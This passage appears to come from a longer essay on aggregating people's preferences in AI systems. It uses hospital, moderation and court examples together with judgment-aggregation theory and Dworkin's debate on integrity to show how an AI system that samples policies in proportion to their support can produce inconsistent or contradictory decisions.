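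The result also requires queries to occur in the same proportions in training as in use. The random labeller becomes a random dictator only if each person's chance of labelling a query is the same for every query and she always chooses the answer she prefers. For example, if German speakers label all the German posts, their weight varies from post to post.

The result also changes if labels vary with how strongly people feel. Suppose R's supporters always choose "remove", while K's supporters feel less strongly and choose "keep" only 70% of the time. Then 72% of the labels favour removal instead of 60%. K's supporters could correct this by exaggerating their preference and always choosing "keep". Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, in their model, such exaggeration always benefits the people who do it when labels are noisy.

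### What the features cannot capture

Assuming that people's welfare is a weighted sum of features still allows for many kinds of preferences. If a person cares more about the difference between one and two years of waiting than between nine and ten, the developer can add the square of the waiting time as another feature. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested whether adding squared features improves predictions. On choices set aside for testing, it raised accuracy from 87.8% to 89.1% for kidney allocation but lowered it for food donation and trolley problems. When people's preferences really included squares, making decisions from the simple features lost between 0.9% and 4.0% of the achievable welfare in the four datasets.

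These results support the model's account of single decisions, but they don't show whether welfare adds up across decisions, because each participant compared two options at a time. Adding features doesn't help if they describe only the answers to one query. For example, someone may lose welfare because they care that a joke was removed when an identical one stayed up the day before. That loss depends on both decisions, so a sum over separate queries leaves it out.

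### A treatment in two stages

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to choose drugs for a two-stage treatment. Under policy A, the patient gets drug A at both stages, and under policy B, she gets drug B at both. Sixty per cent of the doctors support policy A and 40% support policy B. Either drug works well if the patient stays on it, so a consistent course is worth 10. A mixed course is worth only 2, because the second drug can't build on the first.

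If the system draws a drug at each stage, with a 60% chance of A and a 40% chance of B, then on average 36% of patients get A twice, 16% get B twice, and 48% get a mixed course. A consistent course has a value of 10 and a mixed course has a value of 2, so the expected value is 0.52 × 10 + 0.48 × 2 = 6.16. If the system draws only once, at the start, every patient gets a consistent course and the value is 10. The value is also 10 if it draws once per patient or if the hospital commits to either drug.

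The loss grows with the number of linked decisions. If the treatment has five stages and only a fully consistent course is worth 10, sampling at each stage has a 0.6⁵ + 0.4⁵, or about 9%, chance of producing a consistent course. The expected value falls to about 2.7, even though the system follows the doctors' views in exact proportion at every stage.

*Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Mixture Policies* (2021) names these two ways of combining policies. In an episodic mixture, the system picks a policy at the start of an episode, here a patient's treatment, and follows it to the end. In a step mixture, the system picks again after each step or every few steps.

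### Counting states and actions

Additive welfare fails in this example if we value the two drugs separately. It holds if we also record the situation in which the patient gets each drug. A *state* is the situation as the system sees it when it acts, such as "has had drug A". A policy's *state-action occupancy* is how often, on average, the system is in each state and takes each action there. For a process that never ends, researchers use the long-run average or give earlier steps more weight.

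Each of these two procedures gives drug A to 60% of patients at the second stage, but their occupancies differ:

| Second stage | Value | Single draw | Draw at each stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has had A, gets A | 10 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Has had A, gets B | 2 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Has had B, gets A | 2 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Has had B, gets B | 10 | 0.40 | 0.16 |

Multiplying each occupancy by its value and adding the results gives 10 for the single draw and 6.16 for the draw at each stage. A policy's expected value to a person is linear in its occupancy, whatever value she attaches to each combination of state and action. Occupancy therefore has the same role in sequences of decisions as the impact vector has in separate queries. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) use this linearity in *Policy Aggregation* to compare policies that different people prefer.

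### Mixing policies correctly

Value is linear in occupancy, so the way to combine policies is to average their occupancies. *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (2023) points out that averaging the policies' instructions in each state generally gives a different value. Its learning algorithm produces a lottery over policies, but a single policy is needed, so the paper includes a method for converting the lottery into a single policy.

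Suppose the system draws policy *i* with probability *w*ᵢ, and policy *i* leads to state *s* with probability *ρ*ᵢ(*s*). In that state, policy *i* takes action *a* with probability *π*ᵢ(*a* | *s*). Under the lottery, the combination of *s* and *a* therefore occurs with probability Σᵢ *w*ᵢ *ρ*ᵢ(*s*) *π*ᵢ(*a* | *s*). Dividing this by the total probability of being in *s* gives the single policy with the same occupancy:

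*π*(*a* | *s*) = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ *ρ*ᵢ(*s*) *π*ᵢ(*a* | *s*) ÷ Σᵢ *w*ᵢ *ρ*ᵢ(*s*)

The formula weights each policy by how likely it was to have led to the present state. At the start, policies A and B have weights of 60% and 40%. Once a patient has had drug A, only policy A could have led to that state, so its weight rises to 100%. The resulting policy draws once and then continues the drug it started, for a value of 10. Naive mixing goes wrong because it keeps using 60% and 40% even after the first drug shows which policy was drawn.

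The weights can also take values in between. Suppose 30% of patients on drug A have a complication before the second stage, compared with 10% of patients on drug B. If the system sees whether a patient has a complication but not which drug she had, the formula gives policy A a weight of 0.18 ÷ 0.22, or 82%, for patients with complications and 54% for those without. The single policy then gives each drug to the same share of patients as sampling would, both among those with complications and among those without.

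But it no longer produces consistent courses. Without a record of the first drug, the system switches many patients by accident, and only about 55% of patients stay on the same drug. The expected value is 6.4, hardly better than under naive mixing. The formula still matches the occupancies of the states that the system observes, but the value of a treatment also depends on the first drug, which those states don't record. A single stochastic policy can therefore replace a single draw only if the states record every earlier decision that matters for later ones. A chatbot that has access to its previous answers in a conversation can continue in the same direction, but it may have no record of them in a separate conversation.

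The equivalence also holds in long-running processes. In *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (2026), the possible long-run occupancies are exactly the weighted averages of those that fixed, non-random policies produce.

### Moving the dice to the start

Conversely, a policy that randomizes at every step can be turned into a single draw. *Model-Free, Regret-Optimal Best Policy Identification in Online CMDPs* (2023) contains a proof in which the system draws an action in advance for every step and every state that might come up. The resulting list is a deterministic policy, and drawing the list and then following it gives the same occupancy as drawing each action along the way.

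For the naive hospital system, this amounts to a lottery over four courses: A then A, B then B, A then B, and B then A. The last two have no supporters, but together they have a probability of 48%. The hospital loses value because independent draws can combine into policies that neither camp proposed, not because it draws late.

The loss can occur even when everyone agrees about what is valuable. In the treatment example, all the doctors could agree that both consistent courses are worth 10. *Combinations and Mixtures of Optimal Policies in Unichain Markov Decision Processes* proves that a system can switch at random among policies that are all optimal for the same goal, even at every step, without lowering its long-run average reward. But the theorem applies to processes in which every policy keeps returning to every state. An optimal policy must then act well in every state, so the system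 can safely switch to it at any time. In the treatment example, policy A is never used on a patient who has had drug B, so it can be optimal for its own patients and still be a poor choice for that one.

### What equal expectations leave out

Where welfare is additive and the occupancies match, the equivalence is exact, but only for averages. Suppose the week's 100 jokes come from 20 users who each post five:

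| Where the draw happens | Average removals | Standard deviation | Chance that two jokes by one user get the same decision | Chance that two jokes by different users do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per decision | 60 | 4.9 | 52% | 52% |
| Per person | 60 | 11.0 | 100% | 52% |
| Single draw | 60 | 49.0 | 100% | 100% |

The standard deviation measures how far the number of removals typically falls from its average. With a single draw, the platform removes either all 100 jokes or none, so the number removed is never close to 60.

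This can be a reason to prefer repeated draws. Suppose a regulator allows wrongful removals in at most 5% of cases, and R leads to them in 8% of cases while K never does. The 60/40 lottery has an expected rate of 4.8% whether the platform draws once or for every decision, so both methods meet a limit on the expected rate. Drawing for every decision will keep the actual rate over a year close to 4.8%. But if the platform draws only once, it has a 60% chance of choosing R, which would put the rate at about 8% for as long as R is in force.

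Additive welfare also fails in the other direction when people prefer a reliable share to a gamble, as they may. Suppose two groups in an office disagree about which radio station to play, and a listener's enjoyment rises with the square root of her station's share of the day. For someone in the 40% group, hearing her station for 40% of the day is worth 63% of a full day. A single draw with a 40% chance of giving her the whole day is worth only 40%. Repeated draws are better here and worse in the hospital because, in both cases, the value of one decision depends on the others.

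Even policies with the same occupancy can lead to very different courses of events. *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* (2022) describes a policy that repeats an action a fixed number of times and then stops, and constructs one without memory that has the same occupancy. Suppose a patient should take nine daily doses of an antibiotic. If all days count equally, the policy without memory has a 10% chance each day of stopping the treatment. Patients still get nine doses on average, but 10% get none, about 12% get 20 or more, and only about 4% get exactly nine.

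Averages also don't show how each person was treated. If the platform draws a policy once per person, about 12 of its 20 users lose all five of their jokes and the other eight lose none. If it draws one for each decision, about 84% of users can expect to lose between two and four. The expected total under additive welfare is the same in both cases, even if the 12 users posted the same five jokes as the other eight.

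## How sampled decisions come to contradict each other

A system that samples can match people's views in exact proportion on every question and still give inconsistent answers. Suppose moderators can remove a demeaning joke, hide it behind a warning, or keep it as it is. The 60% of users who back R prefer removal to the warning and the warning to keeping. The 40% who back K have the reverse ranking. Some of the platform's apps offer only two of the three treatments, so the system compares treatments in pairs and samples each comparison separately.

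### Cycles that nobody has

Every user's ranking is transitive, which means that anyone who prefers removal to the warning and the warning to keeping also prefers removal to keeping. The sampled answers can instead go round in a circle, and there are two ways for this to happen:

| Removal or warning | Warning or keeping | Removal or keeping | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | Warning | Keeping | 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.144 |
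| Warning | Keeping | Removal | 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.096 |

The sum is 0.24, so the system ends up with a cycle almost a quarter of the time, although no user has one. If the larger camp has a share *p*, the sum is *p*²(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)²*p*, which simplifies to *p*(1 − *p*). It peaks at 25% when the camps are equal and is still 9% when they split 90 to 10.

Most of the other results don't match either camp's ranking. The system reproduces one of the two camps' rankings with probability 0.6³ + 0.4³ = 0.28, and it produces a ranking that neither camp holds with probability 0.48. If the warning is a good compromise, half of these new rankings put it first by luck, but the other half put it last.

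Cycles become more likely with more options. If the camps rank four treatments in opposite orders, the six sampled comparisons contain a cycle about 60% of the time, and with five treatments the figure is 87%. Partial agreement may not help. If K's supporters ranked the warning first, keeping second and removal last, everyone would prefer the warning to keeping, but the chance of a cycle would still be 24%.

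Majority voting can also produce cycles, as in the earlier example with five voters, but only when voters hold at least three different rankings. With two camps, the larger one wins every comparison, so the result is its ranking. A lottery can also avoid cycles if the system draws one user and answers all three questions from her ranking. Each answer has the same probability as under separate draws, but the three answers are consistent with each other.

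### Three judges and a contract

A decision that comes with reasons involves several connected judgments, and voting on them can produce results that contradict each other. In *The Many as One*, the legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager (2004) describe three judges deciding a contract case. Under the law, the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and she breached it.

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
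|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge reasons correctly from her own premises. But a majority finds a valid contract, a majority finds a breach, and a majority finds the defendant not liable. Legal scholars call this the *doctrinal paradox*. It arises because a different pair of judges supports each premise, and only judge 3 accepts both.

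Suppose an AI system picks a judge at random for each of the three questions and copies her answer. It finds a valid contract with probability 2/3, a breach with probability 2/3 and liability with probability 1/3. It contradicts itself if it accepts both premises (probability 4/9) but denies liability (2/3), or if it rejects at least one premise (5/9) but affirms liability (1/3). The probability of a contradiction is therefore 4/9 × 2/3 + 5/9 × 1/3 = 13/27, or about 48%. If the system instead picks one judge and copies all three of her answers, it never contradicts itself, because none of the judges does.

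### An impossibility theorem

Other voting methods don't solve the problem. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, consider a group of two or more people who judge at least two separate propositions, P and Q, along with "P and Q" and its negation. Each person's set of judgments is complete (she accepts every proposition or its negation), consistent (she never accepts both) and deductively closed (she accepts whatever follows from her other judgments, if it is one of the propositions at issue). The group wants a collective set with the same properties, and a procedure that meets three conditions:

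- *Universal domain*: the procedure works for every possible combination of such individual sets.
- *Anonymity*: the result stays the same if people swap their sets of judgments with each other.
- *Systematicity*: the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on who accepts that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

List and Pettit prove that no procedure meets all three conditions and always produces a complete, consistent and deductively closed set.

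The example of the three judges shows why. Exactly two of them accept "there was a valid contract", two accept "there was a breach", and two accept "there wasn't both a valid contract and a breach". Under anonymity and systematicity, only the number of supporters counts, so the procedure must accept all three statements or reject all three. Accepting all three would be contradictory. If the procedure rejects them, completeness requires it to accept that there was both a valid contract and a breach, which implies that there was a valid contract, a statement it has rejected. Adding pairs of judges who disagree about everything extends the argument to any larger odd number. For an even number, it's enough for half the group to accept "P and Q" and the other half to reject it.

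### What each remedy gives up

A group that wants consistent judgments therefore has to give up one of the conditions or accept an incomplete set:

| Remedy | What it gives up | Ruling in the contract case |
|---|---|---|
| Vote on the premises and deduce the conclusion | Systematicity | Liable |
| Let earlier answers bind later ones | Systematicity | Liable only if the court takes up liability last |
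| Draw one judge and adopt her whole set | Anonymity, once the draw is over | Liable with probability 1/3 |
| Accept only what more than two thirds accept | Completeness | No ruling |

Premise-based voting lets the court give reasons for its ruling, but it can lead to a result that nobody wants. In another of List and Pettit's examples, three employees decide whether to forgo a pay rise to buy a safety device. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss is bearable. Each employee rejects a different premise and accepts the other two, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But each premise has a majority, so premise-based voting imposes the sacrifice. Sampling the three premises separately would impose it with probability (2/3)³, or about 30%. People may also disagree about which questions are the premises.

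If earlier answers bind later ones, the questions that happen to come up first get priority. In the contract case, the court can follow the majority on any two of the three questions, and those two answers determine the third. Whatever order it takes them in, the court ends up with the same views as one of the judges. *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (2016) describes a less arbitrary version, the ranked agenda rule, which starts with the judgment that has the most support and adds others in order of support as long as they are consistent with those already accepted. That rule doesn't help here, because the three majority judgments are tied.

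The theorem covers only procedures that return one set of judgments for each combination of individual sets, so it does not apply to a lottery that adopts one judge's whole set. Before the draw, every judge has the same chance of deciding, and the court accepts each proposition with a probability equal to its share of support. The lottery's probabilities therefore satisfy anonymity and systematicity, and its result is always consistent. After the draw, one judge's opinions settle every question, including those on which both of her colleagues disagree with her.

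Groups can also give up universal domain if discussion brings their members' views close enough together. List and Pettit cite a proof that majority voting is consistent when an odd number of people can be arranged in a single line so that, for every proposition, all the supporters are on one side and all the opponents on the other. The majority then agrees with the middle person on every proposition. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) reports a matching result for a median rule, while rules based on other quantiles generally need a more restrictive pattern of views.

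Sampling can still produce contradictions when people agree in this way. Suppose three of five moderators think a joke is about the mayor, the other two think it's about her husband, and all five think it's about only one of them. The moderators can line up as required, and majority voting gives a consistent answer. But a system that samples an answer to each question separately has a 3/5 × 2/5 = 24% chance of concluding that the joke is about both, which all five moderators deny.

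### What precedent does

Courts reduce contradictions between cases by following precedent. A sampling system could do the same by drawing once, when the first demeaning joke came up, and then treating all later jokes of that kind the same way instead of drawing again for each decision.

With linked questions, the system also has to check whether its earlier answers already imply the next one, and sample only if they don't. This prevents cycles, but it makes the probabilities depend on the order of the questions, even when users' opinions stay the same. If the platform first compares removal with keeping, removal wins with probability 60%. If this comparison comes last, the two earlier answers settle it in favour of removal 36% of the time and in favour of keeping 16% of the time. The system samples in the other 48% of cases, so removal wins with probability 0.36 + 0.48 × 0.6 = 64.8%.

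Under majority voting, the order in which cases arrive can reverse the results. *Ways of Criticizing the Court* (Easterbrook, 1982) gives an example in which the nine judges of the US Supreme Court disagree about a constitutional right to privacy. Three judges think it protects both abortion and other private sexual conduct, three think it protects neither, and three think it protects only abortion. If the abortion case comes first, six judges uphold the right. When the sexual conduct case arrives, the six judges who see no relevant difference between the two cases are a majority, so the court has to extend the right. If the sexual conduct case comes first, six judges reject protection, and the court then has to reject it for abortion as well.

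Neither result depends on what the constitution means or on how many judges hold each view. Easterbrook cites a theorem that whoever sets the order of a series of majority votes, each bound by the earlier ones, can make the series end in any rule. He concludes that when there are three or more serious positions, courts do better to relax precedent and accept some inconsistency.

In *Unpacking the Court*, Kornhauser and Sager (1986) reject the claim that courts with several judges are bound to be inconsistent. They call a court consistent if it attaches the same legal consequences to the same circumstances. In their example, three judges with different theories of free speech rule on three laws. They uphold a ban on false advertising, and strike down a ban on leaflets in public places and a ban on companies taking part in referendum campaigns, each by two votes to one. No judge agrees with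 all three rulings, but the court is consistent because the same judges would vote the same way if the same cases came back. It may still lack *coherence*, which requires its decisions to follow from a fairly small set of general principles.

This defence works for a court with fixed members. But if a lottery picked one of the three judges for each case, two identical cases would get the same ruling with probability 5/9. A second round of all three cases would repeat every ruling from the first with probability (5/9)³, or about 17%.

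Kornhauser and Sager mention that the more judges a panel has, the more likely a second panel is to reproduce its result. On the platform, two randomly chosen users agree about a joke 52% of the time. The majorities in two random panels agree 61% of the time when each panel has nine users, and about 96% of the time when each has 101. But panels of 101 nearly always side with R's supporters, so the platform gains this consistency by effectively giving up proportional sampling.

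Precedent creates problems even for a single judge. Kornhauser and Sager imagine a judge who decides a point of law on accidents in her 51st case. By the time the point comes up again in case 451, her decisions about contracts imply the opposite answer. She can't both stay consistent with case 51 and make the law as a whole more coherent. So the timing of a case can change its result unless the judge can foresee every later case.

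These accidents of timing need not last. Fernandez and Ponzetto (2010), in *Stare Decisis*, model judges who have to argue that their rulings fit precedent, which takes more effort the more they change the law. Each judge therefore makes only a small change, and the law tends to become more efficient over time, even without new information. A committed policy can improve in a similar way if the people in charge revise it openly and in small steps, but they have no settled rule to improve if the system draws a policy again for every joke.

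### Does a group have to be coherent?

It may seem unreasonable to expect a group to be as coherent as a person. A single judge who found a valid contract and a breach but no liability would have made a mistake. But a court consists of several people, and a platform may serve millions who disagree with one another.

Easterbrook defends the Supreme Court in roughly this way, using Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem. No method of combining rankings of three or more options can meet all five of these conditions: accept every ranking, respect unanimous preferences, avoid giving one person all the power, compare any two options without regard to the others, and always produce a transitive result. Easterbrook thinks the court can't give up any of the first four, so it's pointless to criticize the court as an institution for failing the fifth. Critics can still demand consistency from each judge, who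 controls her own votes.

This is a fair defence of nine independent judges, but it doesn't carry over well to an AI system. Arrow's theorem shows that its conditions can't all be met, but consistency need not be the one given up. Easterbrook himself notes that a court with a single judge could be consistent, though with drawbacks. A developer can choose how the system combines opinions, and some methods never produce contradictions. Courts have some choice too. Kornhauser and Sager (1993), in *The One and the Many*, propose that judges facing the doctrinal paradox hold a "metavote" on whether to decide by premises or by conclusion. Before voting, they would discuss questions such as whether the result or the reasons for it matter more.

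The objection is right about some groups. *On the many as one* points out that we don't expect the many people in a market to act with one mind, and asks whether legislatures and courts are different. Suppose 60 of 100 websites removed demeaning jokes and 40 kept them. The lack of a coherent policy across the sites would hardly matter, because users could read each site's rules and choose where to post. But if one platform mixed the same two policies in the same proportions, its users couldn't choose which policy applied to them or find out before they posted.

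List and Pettit argue that some groups need consistent judgments because they have to justify their decisions to members or outsiders, and because inconsistent judgments can hardly guide action. Both reasons apply to a system that enforces rules or gives advice, whether or not it has anything like a mind of its own. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin's ideal of integrity in public decisions would add a moral reason to these practical ones. But the practical reasons don't apply to everything an AI system produces.

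### Contradiction and variety

Kornhauser and Sager distinguish preferences from judgments. If one person prefers meat and another prefers fish, neither is wrong, and neither has a reason to reconsider. But if one thinks meat is healthier and the other thinks fish is, at least one of them is wrong.

A chatbot that recommends a steakhouse to one tourist and a fish restaurant to the next is therefore not contradicting itself, as long as both restaurants are good. If 60% of readers like rhyming poems, the chatbot can write rhyming poems 60% of the time, and readers may well enjoy the variety. Committing to one kind of poem would make the chatbot duller without protecting anyone. But if the chatbot tells one person that meat is healthier and another that fish is, it does contradict itself. Whether this does any harm depends on what people do with the answers.

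Contradictions do harm when somebody has to rely on several answers together. Suppose a city's officials disagree about the rules for market stalls, and the city's chatbot samples one official's opinion for each question. It tells a trader that a stall counts as a building, that every building needs a permit, and that her stall doesn't need one. Each answer may be some official's opinion, but all three can't be true. If she builds without a permit and an inspector relies on the first two answers, she may lose the stall.

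This kind of harm can occur without anyone saying anything false. In the earlier hospital example, each drug was a sensible choice, and patients lost out only because the second drug didn't fit the first. A cycle among sampled preferences can do similar harm if someone exploits it. Even restaurant tips can clash with other plans if the chatbot is planning a whole evening and books dinner on one side of town and a concert ten minutes later on the other.

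A collection in which 60% of the poems rhyme may please most readers. But if the chatbot draws again for every line, it will write poems that rhyme in some lines and not others for no apparent reason, and readers who like rhyme and readers who don't may both dislike them. It can avoid this by drawing once for each poem. The trader's questions are harder to separate this way, because a rule about what counts as a building also affects her neighbours, the inspector and anyone who later buys the stall.

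## Equal chances and equal treatment

Two users post the same demeaning joke. The platform draws a policy for each post, gets R for the first and K for the second, and removes only the first. Neither user relied on the other's result, so nobody is harmed in the way the market trader was. But the user whose joke was removed may still feel unfairly treated. The platform can reply that both jokes had the same 60% chance of removal. Whether this is a good reply depends on how much equal chances matter and to whom they matter.

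### A coin toss between two people

Ann and Ben both want the last ticket to a concert. They would enjoy it equally, and neither has a better case for getting it. The organiser could give the ticket to Ann or toss a coin. Most people think the toss is fairer.

In 1967, the economist Peter Diamond used a case like this against John Harsanyi, who had derived a utilitarian way of judging policies from a few conditions on rational choice. On Harsanyi's view, tossing the coin is no better than giving the ticket to Ann. One person gets the ticket however the coin lands, and if it doesn't matter which of them gets it, each possible result is exactly as good as giving it to Ann. By a rule of rational choice called the *sure-thing principle*, an option that is certain to turn out just as well as another can't be better than it.

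Harsanyi also imagined an impartial observer who is equally likely to turn out to be Ann or Ben. If the organiser gives the ticket to Ann, the observer has a 50% chance of getting it, because she has a 50% chance of being Ann. If the organiser tosses a coin, her chance is also 50%. She cares only about this overall chance, so she has no reason to prefer the toss.

Diamond accepted the sure-thing principle for a person's own choices but not for society's. He argued that an individual may care only about outcomes, but that a society also has reason to care about how it reaches its decisions, and that the toss gives Ben a "fair shake". One way to express this view is to add up the square roots of people's chances. Giving the ticket to Ann then scores √1 + √0 = 1, and the toss scores √½ + √½, or about 1.41. Harsanyi's method adds up the chances themselves, which gives 1 in both cases.

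Harsanyi's defenders can reply that if unfairness harms Ben, the harm belongs in the description of the outcome. For Ben, losing a fair toss is different from losing because the organiser never considered him. Neither result of the toss is then equivalent to simply picking Ann, so one can prefer the toss without giving up the sure-thing principle. The difficulty is that an outcome now depends on what could have happened but didn't. Harsanyi's theory also requires that any outcome could be a prize given with certainty, but "Ann gets the ticket after a fair toss" makes no sense as such a prize if nobody tosses a coin.

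Diamond's view also has a problem. Suppose the coin favours Ann. The organiser is again about to give Ann the ticket when the organiser could toss a coin instead, so Ben can repeat the original argument and ask for another toss. The natural answer is that Ben has already had his chance. This seems right, but it means a fair organiser has to take past draws into account.

### What the loser of a lottery receives

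John Broome, in *Fairness* (1990), offers an explanation of why a chance is worth something to a person who then loses. He distinguishes *claims* from other reasons for giving somebody a good. A person has a claim to a good when it is owed to her, for example because of a promise. If Ann would write a helpful review of the concert, the organiser has a reason to give her the ticket but doesn't owe it to her.

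Broome holds that fairness means satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. If two people have equal claims to a cake, each should get half of it. But half a ticket is useless, so either Ann's claim or Ben's will go unsatisfied. An equal chance of getting the ticket is a partial substitute that both can have.

This also explains why the organiser shouldn't choose by alphabetical order. If Ben has a claim, choosing Ann by her name gives him nothing when the organiser could have given him a chance. Alphabetical order would be as good as a lottery if the only problem were that she had no reason to prefer either of them. Broome accepts that other considerations can outweigh fairness, so a lottery isn't always best, even between equal claims such as those of two patients who need the same organ.

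How this applies to the platform depends on who has a claim, and to what. If R's and K's supporters have claims to influence the rules, proportional sampling does very well by Broome's standard. It gives K's supporters more than a chance, since about 40 of the week's 100 jokes stay up.

But the users who posted the jokes also have an interest in how the platform judges them, and their views don't affect their chances. Someone who supports K faces the same 60% risk of removal as someone who supports R. In Diamond's example, the people whose claims justify the toss also win or lose the ticket, whereas here the camps' claims set the probabilities and individual users bear the results.

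### Checkerboard laws

In *Law's Empire* (1986), Ronald Dworkin discussed laws that divide people in a similar way. Crowe quotes two of his examples in *Dworkin on the Value of Integrity*. Dworkin asks why Alabama shouldn't forbid racial discrimination on buses and permit it in restaurants, if its people disagree about it. He also asks why Parliament shouldn't make abortion a crime only for women born in even years, if the British disagree about abortion.

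Dworkin called these *checkerboard* laws. He expected most people to be dismayed by them, and he argued that the familiar political ideals can't explain why.

Dworkin's ideal of fairness was that people should have roughly equal control over political decisions. Westmoreland (1991) explains in *Dworkin and Legal Pragmatism* that this ideal counts in favour of a checkerboard law. If the public is evenly divided over abortion, a law that permits half of all abortions reflects the division exactly.

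Dworkin treated justice as a matter of outcomes, meaning whether people get what they are entitled to. Opponents of abortion think the birth-year law permits many injustices, but fewer than full legalization would. Supporters of abortion rights think it unjustly forbids many abortions, but fewer than a complete ban would. So before anyone knows which side will win, neither side has a reason of justice to refuse the compromise. Dworkin compared this to a case where we can rescue only some of a tyrant's prisoners and shouldn't leave them all behind just because luck may decide who gets out.

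People might instead object that legislators shouldn't vote for something they believe is unjust, but a legislator can vote for the checkerboard law because it's the most she can get. According to Peters's *Foolish Consistency*, Dworkin also thought people would still object if a computer, rather than legislators' votes, produced the law from opinion polls. That computer closely resembles an AI system that samples policies in proportion to their support.

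If fairness favours the checkerboard and justice doesn't rule it out, something else must explain why people reject it. Dworkin inferred another ideal, comparing himself to the astronomers who inferred Neptune's existence from the orbits of other planets. He called this ideal *integrity*, and it requires a government to act on one coherent set of principles towards everyone. Under the birth-year law, the state has to rely on a woman's right to choose when it permits one abortion and reject that right when it punishes another.

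Dworkin objected to internal compromises but not to external ones, a distinction that *Four Arguments Against Compromising Justice Internally* (Besson, 2003) develops. An external compromise is about which scheme of justice to adopt. For example, a moderate inheritance tax can give some weight both to people's freedom to use their property and to equality, while applying the same rates to everyone. An internal compromise adds exceptions that no principle supports, such as permitting abortion only for women with blue eyes.

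By this standard, it matters whether the platform draws between R and K once or repeatedly. A single draw is an odd way to choose a scheme, but everybody then lives under the same one. If the platform draws separately for each user or joke, it makes an internal compromise. The averages from the earlier sections can't show this difference.

### Do we need integrity to reject checkerboards?

Several of Dworkin's critics agree that there is something wrong with the birth-year law but think that ordinary moral standards can explain it.

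Marmor (2004), in *Should We Value Legislative Integrity?*, argues that the checkerboard abortion law is bad because there is no good reason to distinguish between women by their birthdays. He accepts that arbitrary lines are sometimes justified. For example, there is a good reason for a voting law to set a cut-off date of birth, even if nothing favours the exact date chosen. But he sees no good reason for any arbitrary line on abortion. He therefore denies Dworkin's premise that we need a special ideal to condemn the checkerboard law.

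Dworkin could reply that the line is meant to reduce the number of injustices that would occur if the wrong side won. Westmoreland notes that, for this reason, Dworkin didn't consider it arbitrary from the standpoint of justice. The disagreement is then about whether this purpose, or the fair division of power among voters, is a good enough reason to treat two women differently when their situations are the same. On the platform, too, the fact that 40% of users support K is a reason to take K seriously when choosing a rule, but it's much harder to see it as a reason to keep one joke up and remove an identical one.

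Peters rejects the premise that justice is only about outcomes. He thinks just treatment must also be based on relevant reasons. If abortion ought to be legal, a woman who may have one because she was born in 1961 gets the right result, but for an irrelevant reason. So the checkerboard treats everyone it covers unjustly, including the people who benefit from it.

Peters supports this by observing that people's reactions depend on the subject. If a government compromised on hunting by giving licences to a random selection of applicants, most people would mind less than if it compromised in a similar way on abortion or racial discrimination. If the president had the White House painted in two clashing shades of white, people might find it ugly but not morally wrong. Peters argues that if inconsistency were wrong in itself, it should bother us even where justice is not at stake.

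Westmoreland also thinks justice is enough to condemn checkerboards, but he disputes a different assumption, that justice requires minimizing the number of injustices. A state that followed this rule would have to convict an innocent person whenever doing so prevented more injustices than it caused. Anyone who rejects that conclusion already believes that justice limits what may be done to individuals in order to reduce the total number of injustices.

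He adds that integrity may not even rule out checkerboard laws, since a state could pass the birth-year law by consistently following the single principle of minimizing injustices. A platform could likewise adopt "follow each camp's rule in proportion to its support" as its one coherent principle and apply it to everybody. The objection therefore can't rest on coherence alone and has to appeal to what the platform owes each user.

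Crowe accepts integrity but denies that it has value in itself. He compares a legislature to someone drafting a policy statement for a political party. The statement should be consistent with the party's platform, but only because its purpose is to express that platform. Similarly, consistent laws help realize the basic values of a legal system. On this view, the case for a single policy depends on whether people share values that it can serve. R's and K's supporters probably share some, since they agree about most posts.

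Marmor goes further than the other critics and questions whether a whole body of law should be morally coherent. Reasonable people hold incompatible moral views, and he argues that a fully coherent legal system would have to follow one of those views and exclude the rest. Much of the incoherence in real law has respectable causes. Separate agencies pursue different goals, parties bargain, and a new government usually leaves many of its predecessor's laws in place. Marmor thinks this last practice shows respect for the voters who lost.

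This is a good argument for sharing power, but it doesn't support splitting a single rule. A platform could follow R's supporters on demeaning jokes and a different group on nudity, and apply each rule to all users. The combined rules might not fit any one moral theory, but two identical jokes would get the same decision.

### Must a platform repeat its earlier decisions?

If the platform removed a joke yesterday, does consistency give it a reason to remove the same joke today?

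Peters argues that the earlier decision has no moral weight of its own. Suppose a judge allows a woman's weak claim to go ahead partly because he finds her attractive. Later, a man brings an identical claim. If the court allows his claim for the sake of equality, it treats him like the first plaintiff but unlike everyone whose case the courts decided correctly. His result also depends on the accident that her case came first, and indirectly on her looks, which have nothing to do with his claim.

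Peters accepts practical reasons for following precedent. People may have relied on the earlier decision, they can plan better if they know the law, and courts save time if they don't reopen every question. But these are reasons to avoid the bad effects of inconsistency, and they don't make it right to repeat an injustice just because it happened before.

This weakens one complaint about sampling. If removing a joke was wrong, the user who posted it can only ask the platform to restore it, not to remove her neighbour's as well. But Peters's argument doesn't justify sampling, because it depends on courts being separate decision-makers. The first judge didn't know the second plaintiff existed, so he wasn't distinguishing between the two plaintiffs. The second judge may have to choose between following precedent and doing what she thinks is just.

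Peters points out that legislatures, unlike courts, can deal with a whole area of law, make the final decisions in it, change many rules at once and replace old ones completely. They can therefore be consistent without giving up what they believe is just. He also accepts that even a court should make the decisions it controls at any one time consistent with each other.

A platform's AI system is more like a legislature than a series of judges in that its operator controls all the decisions and can change the rule for everybody. If the operator finds that yesterday's decision was wrong, it has a reason to decide differently today and correct the old case. Sampling gives identical jokes different results even though the operator has found no mistake.

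### Is half of justice better than none?

If you think K is the right policy but expect R to win, you may welcome a lottery. Under R, the platform would wrongly remove all 100 jokes, while sampling would leave about 40 of them up. Dworkin thought this reasoning was correct as far as justice is concerned, as the example of the prisoners shows.

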